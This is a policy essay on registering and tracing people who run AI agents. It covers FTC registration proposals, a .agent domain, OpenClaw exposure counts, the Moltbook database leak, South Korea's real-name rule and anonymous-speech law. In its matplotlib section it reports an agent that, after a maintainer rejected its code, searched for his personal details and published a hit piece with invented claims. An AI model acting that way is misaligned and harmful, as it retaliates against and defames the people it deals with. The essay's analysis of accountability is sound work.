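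Warner presents the AI AGENT Act as a remedy for this kind of dominance. In a speech that his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he warned that a few technology companies could become gatekeepers for agents and said that Americans should decide which services they use. Even without a register, gatekeepers can already shut out small competitors. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes the case of Tracy Chou, a software engineer who released an app called Block Party after people harassed her online. It let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. After the app became popular, Twitter withdrew the app's free access, and the start-up collapsed.

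The draft would have required Twitter to offer access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms if Twitter still had enough American users and Block Party had registered. Self-attestation would keep the cost of registering down. The draft also bars the FTC from recognising a certification body that a single provider or platform owns, or that gets most of its revenue from one.

The draft still leaves platforms some ways to obstruct a rival. A platform can charge reasonable fees for heavy use, and it writes its own security standards for agents. If it refuses an agent under those standards, it must report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider can appeal, but the FTC has no deadline for deciding. A start-up may run out of money during a year-long wait that a large company could survive. A deadline for appeals, with temporary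 access for providers whose agents pose no evident danger, would solve much of this problem.

The argument about competition is weaker for a register that asks operators only for a name and address, since filling in a form doesn't give anyone else a monopoly. The argument becomes serious when registration requires a certificate or a bond, and most serious if large platforms turn away everyone who lacks one. People who write agents for their own use would then be the most affected, because they have no customers to share the cost.

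### A .agent address

The Agent Community Foundation wants to build a voluntary register without waiting for Congress. It hopes to run .agent, a new internet domain ending like .com or .edu. Dyson explains in *A critical and timely question* that owners of public-facing agents could register them there if they accepted requirements on transparency and liability. Dyson advises the foundation and was the founding chair of ICANN, the body that assigns these endings.

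The .agent domain would be modeled on .edu, which is open only to educational institutions. A .agent address would show that the agent's owner had agreed to the foundation's rules, and the foundation could presumably withdraw the address from an owner who broke them. The address might also serve as the identifier in signed web requests. Dyson would go further and require everyone who registers an agent to have liability insurance, because an insurer with its own money at risk has a strong reason to examine the agent carefully.

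Applications under ICANN's priority process for community groups were due on 12 August 2026, and Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. Applying costs at least $500,000, including fees and lawyers. If the foundation loses its priority, the domain ending could go to auction, where Dyson expected commercial bidders. The winner might then set prices and registration policies to suit itself, which would repeat the competition problem under a private owner. Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud were among the foundation's supporters when Dyson wrote, but OpenAI and the other best-known AI companies had not joined.

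Dyson expects the .agent ending to suit agents sold to individuals and small businesses. A person who writes an agent for private use could perhaps register it too, but would have to pay for the address and possibly for insurance, and would get little in return until websites gave .agent addresses better treatment. A voluntary register also leaves out anyone who does not want to be found. Its advantage over the bills in Congress is that, if it fails, people who did not register will not have broken the law.

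## OpenClaw and agents run from home computers

A .agent address or an entry in Warner's proposed FTC register makes most sense for a company that offers agents to the public. OpenClaw, by contrast, is a free program that lets people run an AI agent on a computer they own or rent, without opening an account with its makers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and its popularity surged in late January 2026. Its users are the sort of private operators a register would be for, so OpenClaw is a good test of whether a register could reach them.

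### How it runs and who can see it

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously. The owner sends it a request through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The Gateway forwards the request to an AI model, together with files that hold the agent's memory and instructions. The model chooses a step, such as opening a web page. The Gateway carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Owners can also schedule tasks, so an agent may work overnight without a new request. One of the agent's files, SOUL.md, describes its personality in plain English, and the agent can rewrite it.

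Owners choose the model separately. They can use one from Anthropic, OpenAI or MiniMax, or go through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenClaw's *Ollama*, a page about a program for running open-weight models, also describes a "Local only" mode that involves no outside model company. An agent needs expensive hardware to work well this way. OpenClaw's *Local Models*, an undated guide, recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios or the equivalent, at about $30,000 or more. A single 24 GB graphics card handles only lighter requests, and more slowly. Better small models may have reduced the cost since the guide was written.

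According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the agent's memory and session records stay on the owner's machine, but outside services still receive whatever the owner sends through them.

| Company or organisation | What it can see | When it sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the text sent to the model, and the account that sent it | the owner runs the model locally |
| Chat platform | the owner's chat account and, on some services, the messages | the owner uses only the Gateway's own web page |
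| Hosting company | who rents the computer | the computer is at home |
| Website the agent visits | the agent's requests there and any account it uses | the agent never visits |
| OpenClaw Foundation | the software version, operating system and processor type, once a day | the owner switches off update checks |

The Foundation is a nonprofit that has looked after the project since Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenClaw's documentation states that the Foundation never receives prompts, model names or anything that identifies a machine. Its server presumably sees an IP address with each update check, as any web server does, but the Foundation has no list of users. Without one, it cannot alert owners to a dangerous flaw in OpenClaw the way the FAA can email registered drone owners about a wildfire. It can only publish a fix and hope that owners notice.

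### Counting the installations

Security companies count OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet for its control page. By default, the page opens only on the computer running OpenClaw, so a scan finds only the installations that owners have exposed to the internet, often by mistake.

Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet, found 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that Censys searched for the title of OpenClaw's web page, and that most of the pages it found still asked visitors for an access token. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of its own scanning. The total had passed 135,000 when the news report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet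 in latest vibe-coded disaster* was published.

Later figures conflict. In an interview relayed by Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys at the RSAC 2026 conference and found almost 500,000 installations. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which also uses Censys data, gives 63,070 for 31 March. The lower figure includes only installations that answered a probe that day. A search that also picked up dead or mistaken entries could produce the higher figure.

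None of these figures counts operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the first 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard found were at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had several. A team can also share one installation. The figures also leave out most careful owners. The security company Modat found 1,487 computers announcing OpenClaw through a protocol meant for local networks, but could open the control page on only 88 of them (6%). Dividing the other counts by 6% would give a far larger total, but Modat's computers were mostly rented servers and may not resemble the rest. A model provider could probably get closer to the number of operators by counting the accounts that send it requests from OpenClaw.

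The scans show that many "home" agents run in data centres. Censys found at least 30% of the installations it detected on Alibaba Cloud, though it cautioned that its method may detect installations at some hosting companies more easily than at others. Alibaba Cloud could pass a warning on to the customers who own those installations. CyberDesserts attributes the fall in exposed installations partly to public warnings. Some owners may just have lost interest, but if the warnings helped, they did so without a register.

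An exposed installation can also make an identifier misleading. According to Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), outsiders can use a badly configured control page to read every credential the agent uses, including signing keys, and impersonate its owner. If the agent signed its web requests, someone who stole its key could sign requests too, and the signature would lead an investigator to the owner.

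### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026 and became an unintended test of a loosely run agent register. It kept a record of each agent and a separate record of the agent's human owner, which included the owner's email address and handle on the social network X. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz got into the database and found 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner.

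Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a short program, because the site did not limit how fast they signed up. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system, so people could post as agents. The 1.5 million figure is therefore a poor measure of how many agents were running, and a few owners with very large fleets could account for most of it. The owner count is more informative, although nobody had verified the owners either. A government that registered agents one by one could expect the same inflation unless it charged a fee for each entry.

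One wrong setting had left the database open, so anybody could read the owners' email addresses and the secret tokens that agents used to log in. Anyone with a token could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the result "attribution ambiguity". A post under an agent's name might have come from the agent, its owner, or a stranger who had copied the token. Moltbook closed the last of the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. An official register would presumably be more secure, but it would also hold more data worth stealing.

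### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. Shambaugh's four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is the main account of what happened.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It used an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh, who had written up the task so that new programmers could learn from it, closed the proposal. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it.

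The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first post, the agent searched the web for personal information about him, accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

Up to this point, an identifier would have changed little, because the account was recognisably an OpenClaw agent's and kept the same name from the proposal to the attack. Its openness about being an AI led to the refusal, which gives future operators a reason to hide that their agents are AIs. But Shambaugh had no record connecting the account to a person.

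Shambaugh searched publicly for the agent's owner. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This suggested that a program was acting alone, but it didn't reveal who owned it. He asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could prove it without giving a name by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

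The operator came forward anonymously, and the AI Incident Database reproduces Shambaugh's post describing their explanation. The operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Arbel and colleagues observe that a "single" agent is often a combination of instances based on different models, and MJ Rathbun seems to have been such a combination.

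If GitHub had required agents to carry a registered pseudonymous identifier, Shambaugh could have sent the operator a complaint on the first day, though it might not have achieved much. The operator says that when the agent reported the bad reactions to its post, they replied only that it "should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack. A letter from an authority that could fine them might have worked better.

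A register also could not have established who wrote the attack. The operator denied ordering it or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed it and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an agent. The agent's SOUL.md included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech, but no instruction to attack anyone. A court could hold a named operator responsible for careless supervision, but it would also need the agent's logs and the operator's messages to the agent to decide whether the operator had planned the attack.

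Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. A public register like the one for amateur radio would have given the operator's name to everyone angry about the story. This case favours a register that only an authorised body can search. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive, but the operator's name is still not public.

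This operator ran an experiment in public and later admitted it, so they might well have filled in a short registration form, but someone who had set out to harass Shambaugh would have had a strong reason not to.

### The open-source objection

OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute its code. By early March 2026, users had made 47,700 copies of the project on GitHub. If a law required the Foundation to build an identifier into every new version, an owner could delete the code that sends it, or have an AI model delete it, and publish the altered version. Versions released before the law would not have the identifier. Owners could also remove a lock like the one that grounds a drone when its Remote ID fails.

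A stricter law could hold authors responsible for who uses their code. A volunteer who fixes a bug in OpenClaw doesn't know who will run it. To police its users, the Foundation would have to demand names, track installations and turn people away, and criminals could still use older copies. It would have to do this work on donations, since it has nothing to sell, and it would be collecting data that many people run their own software to avoid sharing. Some volunteers would stop publishing and others would publish anonymously, so students and researchers would have less code to learn from and fewer people would look for flaws in it.

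It is also unclear whose code the law would cover. A competent programmer can write an agent's basic loop, which asks a model for a step, carries it out and asks again, in an afternoon. Applying the duty to everyone who writes such a loop would cover an enormous number of private scripts, while applying it only to well-known projects would penalise the ones that are easiest to inspect.

As an argument against duties on authors, this is convincing. It does not show that the people who run agents should have no duties.

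### Making operators responsible

A law could instead put the duty on whoever runs the agent, as the Remote ID rule does with home-built drones. Publishing agent software without an identifier would stay legal, but letting an agent deal with strangers without one would be an offence. Shambaugh calls for similar rules that would make operators liable, make an agent's owner traceable, and require platforms to enforce both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that tying an agent's actions to a person or company can help others trust it.

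The duty could begin when an agent publishes something, writes to strangers or spends money. MJ Rathbun would have come under the rule from its first proposal. OpenClaw lists inbox summaries and reminders among its main everyday uses, and the rule would not need to cover an agent that does only these things, because it concerns only its owner.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a law article that goes further. The article tests five kinds of legal liability on agents that have no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that all five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. It proposes six layers of regulation, borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension. The diagnosis fits the matplotlib case well, but registration depends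 on the unidentified operator coming forward, and suspension depends on somebody being able to switch off a program on that person's home computer.

A high compliance rate could hide this weakness. Suppose 10,000 people run agents that deal with strangers, and 100 of them cause serious trouble in a year, 60 on purpose and 40 by accident. If none of the 60 registers but 80% of everyone else does, the compliance rate is almost 80%, but the register contains only 32 of the 100 people who cause serious trouble.

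### Records that companies already keep

Another reply is that a new register is unnecessary because model providers, hosting companies and payment firms already know their customers. A law could require them to keep those records for a fixed time, forward complaints to the customer, and disclose a name only on a legal order. That would put the duty on far fewer parties, and it would cover owners who had never heard of the law. A model provider can also close an account, and a host can switch off a rented computer.

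This might have worked for MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh wrote of "zero traceability", which was true for a private person with no legal powers. But an investigator with a court order could have asked GitHub for the account's details and then asked each large model provider to search its logs for the text of the blog post. If the provider that generated the text still had the logs, it would have found an account and perhaps a payment card. Using several providers would have slowed the search without making it hopeless.

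Some of these records identify the operator better than others, though. A bank has usually checked a cardholder's identity, while a website offering free accounts may hold only an email address. When a request goes through a service like OpenRouter, the model's maker may know only that it came from there. An operator who routinely switches providers, as this one did, would lose little if one account were closed. A court order costs far more than most victims could justify spending over a rude blog post or a weekend of dropped airline reservations, so the duty to forward complaints would probably help more people than the duty to disclose names.

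### An open-weight model on home hardware

These replies are weakest for an operator who also runs the model. The details depend on where it runs.

| Record that could lead to the operator | Commercial model, agent at home | Open-weight model on a rented computer | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's account and logs | yes | no | no |
| Hosting company's customer record | no | yes | no |
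| Home internet provider's subscriber record | yes | perhaps, from logins to the rented computer | yes |
| Accounts the agent uses on websites | yes, if it has any | yes, if it has any | yes, if it has any |
| Payment record for what the agent buys | only if it pays | only if it pays | only if it pays |

Probably few operators belong in the last column. Ollama offers to run models on its own servers, and the recommended home equipment costs $30,000, which is too much for most hobbyists, though a serious criminal could afford it.

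If MJ Rathbun's operator had owned such equipment, no model provider would have had a copy of the blog post. GitHub would still have had the account, because the agent used GitHub to propose its code and publish its attack. GitHub might also have logged the internet address, which the operator's internet provider could match to a household unless the operator had hidden it with a relay service such as a VPN. Payment firms would have had no records, because the agent bought nothing to carry out the attack.

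So the most dependable record is the one held by the platform where the harm happens. GitHub could require every agent's account to name a verified owner, whatever model the agent uses and wherever it runs, and refuse accounts that don't. This asks nothing of OpenClaw's developers and gives operators a reason to comply. But it covers only accounts declared as agents, unless the platform also verifies its human users.

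### Attackers with open models and resold accounts

A deliberate attacker can get around both replies by running an open model or by using a commercial model through a reseller who lacks the provider's permission.

When an agent runs on an open model, investigators have no commercial provider's logs to consult. Resold access is worse in one respect, because the logs exist but lead to the wrong person. The account may belong to a reseller or to a customer whose key was stolen. Such keys are not hard to get. Wiz, for example, found OpenAI keys in plain text in private messages that Moltbook had exposed. SecurityScorecard considers it fairly certain that somebody will try to build a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers, from exposed OpenClaw installations. An agent in such a botnet could be correctly registered to an owner who didn't know what it was doing.

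Even at the highest plausible compliance rate, such attackers would not register. A register could help someone reach the owners of hijacked agents, who need to be told quickly and would mostly be glad to know.

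## South Korea's real-name rule and the privacy objection

A register of people who run AI agents could help somebody warn the owner of a hijacked agent, but a thief could copy the names in it or a government could use them for another purpose. From July 2007 to August 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The rule applied to people writing their own comments, but it bears on most of what critics fear from a register of people who run AI agents, including a very large theft of data.

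### How the rule worked

Online abuse had become a political issue in South Korea by 2005. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) describe a young woman who refused to clean up after her dog on a subway train. A witness posted photographs, strangers identified her within days, and people started asking for information about her parents. Parliament passed the real-name rule in January 2007.

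The real-name rule still let people post under nicknames, but the website could link each nickname to a person. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012) explains that a website usually asked a credit-rating agency to check the user's name against their resident registration number, the 13-digit number that identifies each citizen. The website then had to keep the verification information until six months after the post came down.

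The duty fell on websites. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), the regulator from 2008, could order a site to comply and fine it up to 30 million won (about $26,000) if it refused. At first the rule covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all types of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. It reached 167 in 2010 and fell to 146 in 2011.

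The rule covered so few websites that they were easy to supervise, but there seems to be no published compliance rate for them or their users. The Korea Times' *Identity Theft Hits Portal Sites* (2007) reported that more than nine million subscribers to Naver, the largest portal, had checked which usernames existed under their identity and had erased 104,000 of them. The ministry did not know how many of the erased usernames belonged to identity thieves.

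People who disliked the rule could often avoid it legally. The KCC exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks. Han and Kim (2011) link the fall from 167 sites to 146 to websites that let readers comment through social media accounts instead. In 2009, Google switched off YouTube uploads and comments for South Korean users. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), users could restore both just by changing their country setting.

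### Did people become more polite?

Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from the political forum of a large portal, where people used nicknames. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and did the same for the previous summer, when there was no rule. They also examined a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, where the rule should have made little difference.

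| Share of posts containing swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Portal forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal forum, same period in 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper forum, same period in 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007 after rising by 0.73 points in the same weeks of 2006, so the rule may have reduced it by about 2.2 points. But by the same calculation, the rule increased swearing on the newspaper forum by almost 1.8 points, which is hard to believe. The newspaper forum was much smaller, so its figures probably vary more. Even so, a good part of the portal's improvement could be due to chance or a change in the news.

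Cho and Kim also counted 52 slanderous expressions and report that the share of portal posts containing one fell from 31.2% to 22.7%, but the post counts in the same table imply a smaller fall, to about 28%. Users who already swore did not clearly change their behavior. Of 199 people who had sworn on the portal in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% of a similar group in 2006. The overall decline may have come partly from a change in who was posting.

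Woo, Na and Choi (2010) studied a community site and found less slander and swearing in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. The numbers of posts, replies and participants fell, and people deleted more of what they had written. Huanqiu gives figures for what appears to be this study. Slanderous replies fell from 13.9% to 12.2%, and the average number of participants, counted by internet address, fell from 2,585 to 737. Cho and Kim note that the study covered only the ten days before and after the change. They found 16% fewer daily posts on the portal over three weeks, but no clear drop in the number of people posting, and activity later recovered.

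The KCC's own research found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 points in 2008. The 2007 figure is identical to the other study's, so press accounts may have mixed up the two. The rule may have made some forums slightly more civil, but it is uncertain how much it reduced participation.

The effect was weak partly because most large websites already verified people when they signed up. Existing members did not have to do anything new, and many may not have felt any less anonymous.

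### The theft from Nate and Cyworld

In July 2011, hackers broke into the network of SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011) reported that they took the data of about 35 million users, including names, email addresses, passwords and resident registration numbers. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. According to Yoon (2011), 35 million was the number of distinct members across the two sites, and the number of records stolen was still uncertain. The company had encrypted the passwords and resident registration numbers.

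The thieves recorded an administrator's keystrokes, logged in with the stolen password and copied the records into a file of about ten gigabytes. They did not have to break the encryption that protected access to the database. When users sued, the Supreme Court of Korea (2018) dismissed their appeal because the users had not shown that the company broke its legal duties to protect their data. The judges thought a company should normally make administrators log out after work, but logging out would not have stopped the theft because the thieves already had the password. Victims of a serious leak can therefore be left without compensation.

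Critics immediately blamed the real-name rule. In *Calls mount for overhaul of Internet security system*, Kim (2011) quotes Jang Yeo-gyeong, a security expert at an activist group, who argued that matching online and real identities so thoroughly invited hackers. The rule covered Nate, which a ministry notice from September 2007 lists among the first 35 operators. It required Nate to keep verification information, possibly for years if a post stayed up.

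But websites were already collecting resident numbers before the rule. Cho and Kim say most large sites did so before 2007, and Kim says virtually all Korean websites demanded them, even for email. In 2008, hackers stole the data of 11 million users from Auction, an online marketplace, a type of site the rule did not yet cover. SK Communications would probably have held much of the same data in 2011 without the rule. The rule made it harder for large sites to stop collecting the numbers and gave them an official reason to continue. Nobody appears to have estimated how many fewer records the thieves would have found without the rule.

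According to Google's Korean developer blog (2013), a separate law that took effect on 18 August 2012 barred online services from collecting resident numbers, with exceptions such as companies officially appointed to verify identity.

### Why the court struck the rule down

Five days later, the Constitutional Court unanimously held the rule unconstitutional. An online news company and three people who had been unable to post anonymously had brought the case. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identification was a suitable way to pursue it. But they found that a milder measure would be enough and that the public benefit did not outweigh the harm.

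On the first point, the judges pointed out that police could often trace an offender through an internet address, that websites could remove or block harmful posts, and that victims could already sue. An offender might avoid being traced by using somebody else's computer, but might also get around the real-name rule by using somebody else's resident number. The judges also thought the rule was badly drafted. Its wording covered people who only read a forum, and it depended on estimates of daily users that nobody could make accurately. They held that by collecting everyone's identity in advance, the state "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

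On the second, the judges noted that the KCC's own research did not show a significant fall in defamatory posts. South Koreans could move to foreign websites, which hurt domestic companies without making anyone more accountable. People unsure of what the law prohibited might keep quiet, foreigners without a resident number could not post at all, and the stored data might leak or be used for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The court concluded that the rule violated users' freedom to speak anonymously, their control over their personal data and the freedom of the press.

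In the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court struck down a separate rule for news sites at election time. But Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that it narrowly upheld identity checks on forums run by public institutions. In October 2019, ETNews reported that most South Korean internet services still verified their users, even though the general rule had ended.

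### What a register of agent operators could expose

The privacy objection combines several worries, and a design that answers one may do nothing for the others.

Resident numbers connected South Koreans' accounts with one another and with their offline records. An agent's identifier could do the same across every site the agent uses. If a man's agent shows the same code to a job board, a clinic and a trade union, those organisations can combine their logs without knowing his name. A single purchase with a delivery address then links his name to the combined logs.

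People who register know how the government uses the list today, but not how it will use it later. The FAA widened police access to drone records after owners had supplied them, and Beijing still had its list of drone owners after they lost the right to own drones. A list of people who run AI agents might interest tax inspectors, immigration officers or a future government that wanted to restrict open-weight models.

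The damage from the theft of a register depends on what it holds. The amateur radio database contains few secrets to steal because it is public, although that also means licensees' details are already exposed. A register that stored each agent's permissions and the websites it had visited would be much more valuable to a thief than one that stored an email address.

**Loss of anonymous speech.** Someone who fears an employer or an abusive relative may not trust an official promise of confidentiality. Leitner's *Anonymity, Privacy, and Expressive Equality* (2015) argues that identification burdens vulnerable groups more than others, and that the Korean court overlooked this main harm. Agent registration could easily have the same effect. A migrant worker who needs an agent to write a complaint in good Korean or English would have to register, while a fluent colleague could write the same complaint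 without registering.

### Anonymous leaflets and automated posts

American courts have protected anonymous speech more firmly than most other countries' courts. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 because state law required election leaflets to carry the author's name and address.

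The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that "anonymity is a shield from the tyranny of the majority." Because the law burdened political speech, Ohio had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. The state said its aims were to inform voters and prevent fraud and libel. The justices replied that a private citizen's name adds little to a reader's ability to judge a leaflet, and that Ohio already had laws against false statements in campaigns. The Korean court used much the same argument about existing laws seventeen years later.

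A confidential register would be less intrusive than a name printed on every leaflet, but it might still be unconstitutional. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit, in their own names, before going door to door to promote a cause. It suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have been acceptable. Courts would thus be much more likely to uphold a duty to register agents that shop than one covering agents that publish opinions.

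Whether *McIntyre* covers an agent's posts probably depends on what the operator did. If McIntyre had written the leaflet and an agent had emailed it to her neighbours, the speech would plainly be hers. It should also be hers if she had told the agent what to argue and approved its draft, since politicians do not lose their rights by employing speechwriters. The hard case is MJ Rathbun, an agent that published a post attacking a matplotlib maintainer. Its operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, so it is hard to call the post the operator's own expression.

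No Supreme Court decision settles this. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But readers have some right to receive information, and a law that names "agents" will also reach people who use them as writing tools. An operator also cannot easily claim both that a post is protected personal expression and that the agent alone was responsible for it. A court might protect the operator's anonymity if the post was the operator's own expression and protect it less if the agent alone was responsible, but it would first have to know what the operator did.

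The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so GitHub could choose to ask for verified owners without raising the *McIntyre* question. A law forcing it to ask would raise that question directly.

### Agent IDs as an instrument of control

Some critics fear that agent IDs could expose people's private lives to governments, which they consider worse than a leaked list. Under some proposals, an ID would certify that an agent is safe. Before issuing one, the issuer might need to examine the agent's model, memory and instructions. A personal agent's memory could include its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships, and a government that ran the issuer could search all of this at once. Civil oversight might restrain the government in a liberal democracy, but most people do not live in one. The critics would therefore require full IDs only for agents run by companies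 and governments. Personal agents would carry at most a simple user ID, which a court could order somebody to trace.

This is a good argument against putting an agent's instructions or memory into its ID, which Chan and colleagues list as a possibility. It is less persuasive against a bare code, which reveals far less. But even a bare code gives its issuer power if banks, shops and forums refuse agents without one. A government could withdraw a journalist's code and shut the journalist's agent out of all of them, without a trial and without needing to read the agent's activity.

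Exempting private individuals would also exempt most of the operators who are hard to find. The simple user ID that critics suggested is a more useful compromise, provided the site cannot use it to learn about the rest of the person's life.

### Codes that hide the name

The simplest design is a sealed register, which reveals the name of the operator behind an agent's code only when a court orders it. The operator's privacy then depends largely on how readily courts issue such orders. An influential New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), requires someone suing an anonymous internet user to try to notify that user, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Without a test like this, an employer could file a weak lawsuit just to learn a critic's name.

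The pairwise identifiers described earlier reduce linking across websites by giving each website a different code. The software can calculate each code as *H(s, w)*, where *s* is a secret number, *w* is the website's name and *H* is a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The same secret always produces the same code on the same website, so a ban there still works.

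*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer check that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The issuer then signs the credential, and the secret stays on the person's device. When a website asks, the device sends a code for that site with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the code comes from a validly signed credential and reveals nothing else. The website learns that a real person is behind the account but not who, and the issuer does not learn where the person used the credential.

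Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use these credentials to vouch for their agents. A person who got one credential from each of five issuers might have five codes on a website, but could not create a million. Moltbook could have limited the number of agents per person this way without collecting email addresses.

### A nurse and two forums

Suppose a nurse's agent posts about dangerous staffing levels on a newspaper's forum and asks questions on a forum for people with depression. Neither forum needs her name. Her hospital sues over one of the staffing posts and persuades a judge to order disclosure of her identity.

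| Who | One code everywhere, sealed register | A different code for each site, sealed register | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | her code and posts, which it can match with the other forum's | a code and posts it cannot match | a code it cannot match, and proof of a real person |
| Depression forum | the same code and her questions | a different code and her questions | a different code, and proof of a real person |
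| Issuer | her name and code, and any sites that check it with the issuer | her name and both codes, and any sites that check them | her name and that she has a credential |
| Court, from the issuer | who wrote the post | who wrote the post | nothing linking her to the post |

With the personhood credential, the judge would still have to ask the newspaper for her internet address and then ask an internet provider whose it was. The credential protects her privacy well but makes her no easier to hold responsible. Personhood credentials are better at limiting fake accounts than at tracing harmful acts, so they cannot replace a register meant for tracing.

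Cryptographers have designs that fall in between. Her agent could attach her encrypted name to each post, with a proof that it matches the name on her credential. The issuer, a court and a privacy regulator could each hold part of the key, and any two of them would have to cooperate to decrypt the name. The newspaper would see only the encrypted name and the issuer would not know where she posts, but the court could get the name behind one post without opening the depression forum's records. Such a system is harder to build and explain than a sealed register, and every website would have to store the encrypted names.

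### What would remain exposed

None of these designs hides what the nurse writes. If she mentions a particular night shift, her manager may recognise her without a code. Websites can also compare internet addresses, writing style and when her agent is active. Any site that delivers goods or takes an ordinary card payment will probably learn her name.

A dishonest registry can look up anyone whose code it holds, even without a court order. With personhood credentials, a dishonest issuer has less to look up, but it can refuse credentials to people it dislikes or issue them to people who do not exist. A government that invented 100,000 citizens could fill a forum with supporters who would all pass as real people. Using several independent issuers makes refusal less damaging, but it also gives everyone more codes, and a single corrupt issuer can still give credentials to invented people. The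 mathematics also works only if the secret stays on the user's device, and an issuer that wrote the app could make it send back a copy.

Splitting a key among three bodies offers little protection if the same ministry controls all three, or if judges approve every request. A state could also change the rules and order websites to collect real names alongside the codes, as South Korea did for users who posted under nicknames. Even then, an issuer that never receives records of where people use their credentials would have no record of past use to hand over. A thief who stole its list would learn who held a credential but not what they had posted.
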